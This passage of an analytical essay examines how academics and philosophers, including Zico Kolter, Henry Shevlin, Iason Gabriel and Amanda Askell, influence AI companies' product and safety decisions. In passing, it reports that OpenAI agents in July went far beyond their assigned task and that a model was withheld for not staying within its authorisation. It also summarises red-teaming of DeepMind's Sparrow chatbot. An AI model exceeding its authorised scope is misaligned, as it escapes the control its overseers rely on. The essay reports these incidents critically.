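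Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by 10 September, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) ("OpenAI announces that a well-known AI doomer is joining its board as safety scrutiny tightens"). The committee had the final say over Astra, a model that OpenAI had released the week before, according to the same report. Directors normally stay silent during an investigation, but Kolter's silence means that outsiders know less about his part in these decisions than about Scott Aaronson's unsuccessful effort to get OpenAI to adopt his watermark.

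Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). The agents in July had failed in the same way, by going far beyond the task OpenAI had given them. Neither Parks's article nor CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* identified who made the decision. If the committee made it, this would be the clearest known case of an academic helping to withhold a product, but if OpenAI's managers decided first and the committee agreed, Kolter's presence may have changed nothing.

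### Henry Shevlin, philosopher at Google DeepMind

Shevlin started at DeepMind in May 2026 with the job title Philosopher. He works on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a human can). He planned to continue teaching and doing research at Cambridge part-time, according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*. In November his website still described him as a philosopher at both institutions, so he has a joint appointment in the ordinary sense, unlike Kolter.

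The announcements list his subjects but give him no authority over products. Those subjects could still lead to product decisions, such as how Google's Gemini models should answer a user who asks whether they are conscious, or whether a companion chatbot should discourage a lonely person from spending all evening with it. Google could settle the second question by looking only at how long people use the product, but a philosopher might persuade the team to also ask whether those people are better off.

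There is little output to judge so far. Shevlin's site lists essays from April, May and June 2026, at least one of which predates the job. No published Google policy or product change is credited to him. Half a year is a short time, though, and much of a new employee's work in that period is internal.

Critics of company ethics often call posts like Shevlin's at DeepMind "ethics washing", meaning that a company gains a reputation for taking ethics seriously without changing what it builds. A philosopher's salary is tiny compared with the cost of training a large model, and Shevlin's appointment got international press coverage before he started. He calls himself a "congenital AI optimist", so DeepMind may have picked someone unlikely to oppose its main plans, although an optimist can still object to particular products.

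Shevlin gave a different reason for taking the job. He said in his announcement, quoted in NDTV's *Google DeepMind Hires 'Philosopher' To Work On Machine Consciousness*, that he could now work on his long-standing questions with "the resources and urgency" of a leading AI laboratory. More broadly, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti accepted in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) that companies use the language of ethics to avoid regulation, but argued that this is no reason to dismiss moral philosophy.

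Both sides could be right, since DeepMind may have appointed Shevlin for good publicity and then found his advice useful. The critics' case would be stronger if he never saw unreleased models, or if he never disagreed with the company in his published work. It would be weaker if the company changed Gemini and cited his arguments as the reason.

### Iason Gabriel's longer record

Iason Gabriel, another philosopher at DeepMind, has been in the industry much longer. He was a fellow at St John's College, Oxford, where he taught political theory, and did crisis work for the United Nations in Sudan and Lebanon. Baird (2026) recounts in *‘There’s this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?’* that a friend told Gabriel in 2017 that he should apply to DeepMind. Gabriel moved to the company, so his record shows what a philosopher can do there without a joint appointment.

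In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel argued that designers cannot avoid moral questions by making AI follow instructions. An AI might act on what a person says, what they mean, what they would want if they were better informed, or what is good for them, and these can conflict. He also argued that people disagree too deeply for designers to build in one correct moral theory, and that designers should instead look for principles that people with different beliefs could all accept as fair.

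He and his colleagues then tried to find such principles by experiment. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, asked 2,508 people across five studies to choose how an AI assistant should help a group. The studies drew on the philosopher John Rawls's proposal that people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. People who did not know whether they would be well or badly off in the group were more likely to choose an assistant that gave priority to the worst-off. The work brought an academic idea into a company's research agenda, though it does not establish that any Google product helps the worst-off first.

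Gabriel also worked with the engineers who trained models. He was one of more than 30 co-authors of a 2022 paper on Sparrow, a DeepMind research chatbot. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues gave Sparrow 23 rules, including one against pretending to be human. They asked people to try to make it break a particular rule, used the results to train a second model to detect violations, and penalised Sparrow for breaking rules during training. After this training, people who tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a rule still succeeded 8% of the time.

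Such rules turn a moral judgement into something engineers can test, which an essay on consciousness does not do by itself. But the Sparrow paper has so many authors that nobody outside DeepMind can tell which rules Gabriel influenced. Sparrow also remained a research system, and companies that sell chatbots would have needed rules against threats and false claims anyway.

Amanda Askell, a philosopher by training, works even closer to a product. NDTV notes that she is a member of Anthropic's technical staff and helps shape the personality and ethical behaviour of its Claude models. She is a full-time employee without a university post, so her case supports hiring philosophers more than sharing them with a university.

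### Authority and closeness

| Person | Formal power | What they are known to have done | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Senior executive, but with unclear authority over the Maven contract | Advised colleagues to keep AI out of the publicity | Took the contract, then declined to renew it after staff protested |
| Kolter | Chairs a committee that can halt a release | Testified that it had formally requested two delays | Did not resist, by his account |
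| Shevlin | No known power to stop a product | Started work and published essays | Nothing public so far |
| Gabriel | No known power to stop a product | Co-wrote research on values, fairness and a chatbot's rules | Trained a research chatbot to follow the rules |

There is much more evidence about closeness to researchers than about formal power, because researchers publish. One can read Gabriel's arguments, see the experiments that followed and check who took part. Nearly all of this evidence concerns the research agenda, whereas the two delays that Kolter described concern actual releases. I would give those two delays more weight than a long list of papers when judging whether an academic can change what a company does, and not just what it studies.

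Li's case shows that seniority is not the same as formal power. She ranked far above most of the employees who signed the letter, but her rank came with responsibility for Google Cloud's success. Kolter's position is stronger because he has a veto and a legal duty to disregard profit. Gebru had neither when she co-led a team at Google, and she lost her job there after a dispute over a paper.

The break-in shows that a veto is not enough either. Kolter had the authority to demand safer tests but may not have known he needed to use it, while some OpenAI staff saw the warning signs and did not treat them as an emergency. A few researchers who worked inside OpenAI but reported to the committee could have told it about those signs. The California agreement already obliges the company to give the nonprofit the staff and access it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board decides if the two disagree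 about how much that is.

OpenAI has also promised to publish a report on progress toward its mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to include when and how the committee had delayed or halted a model. If the report also gave the planned and actual release dates and listed what changed between them, outsiders could judge whether the two delays had made a model safer.
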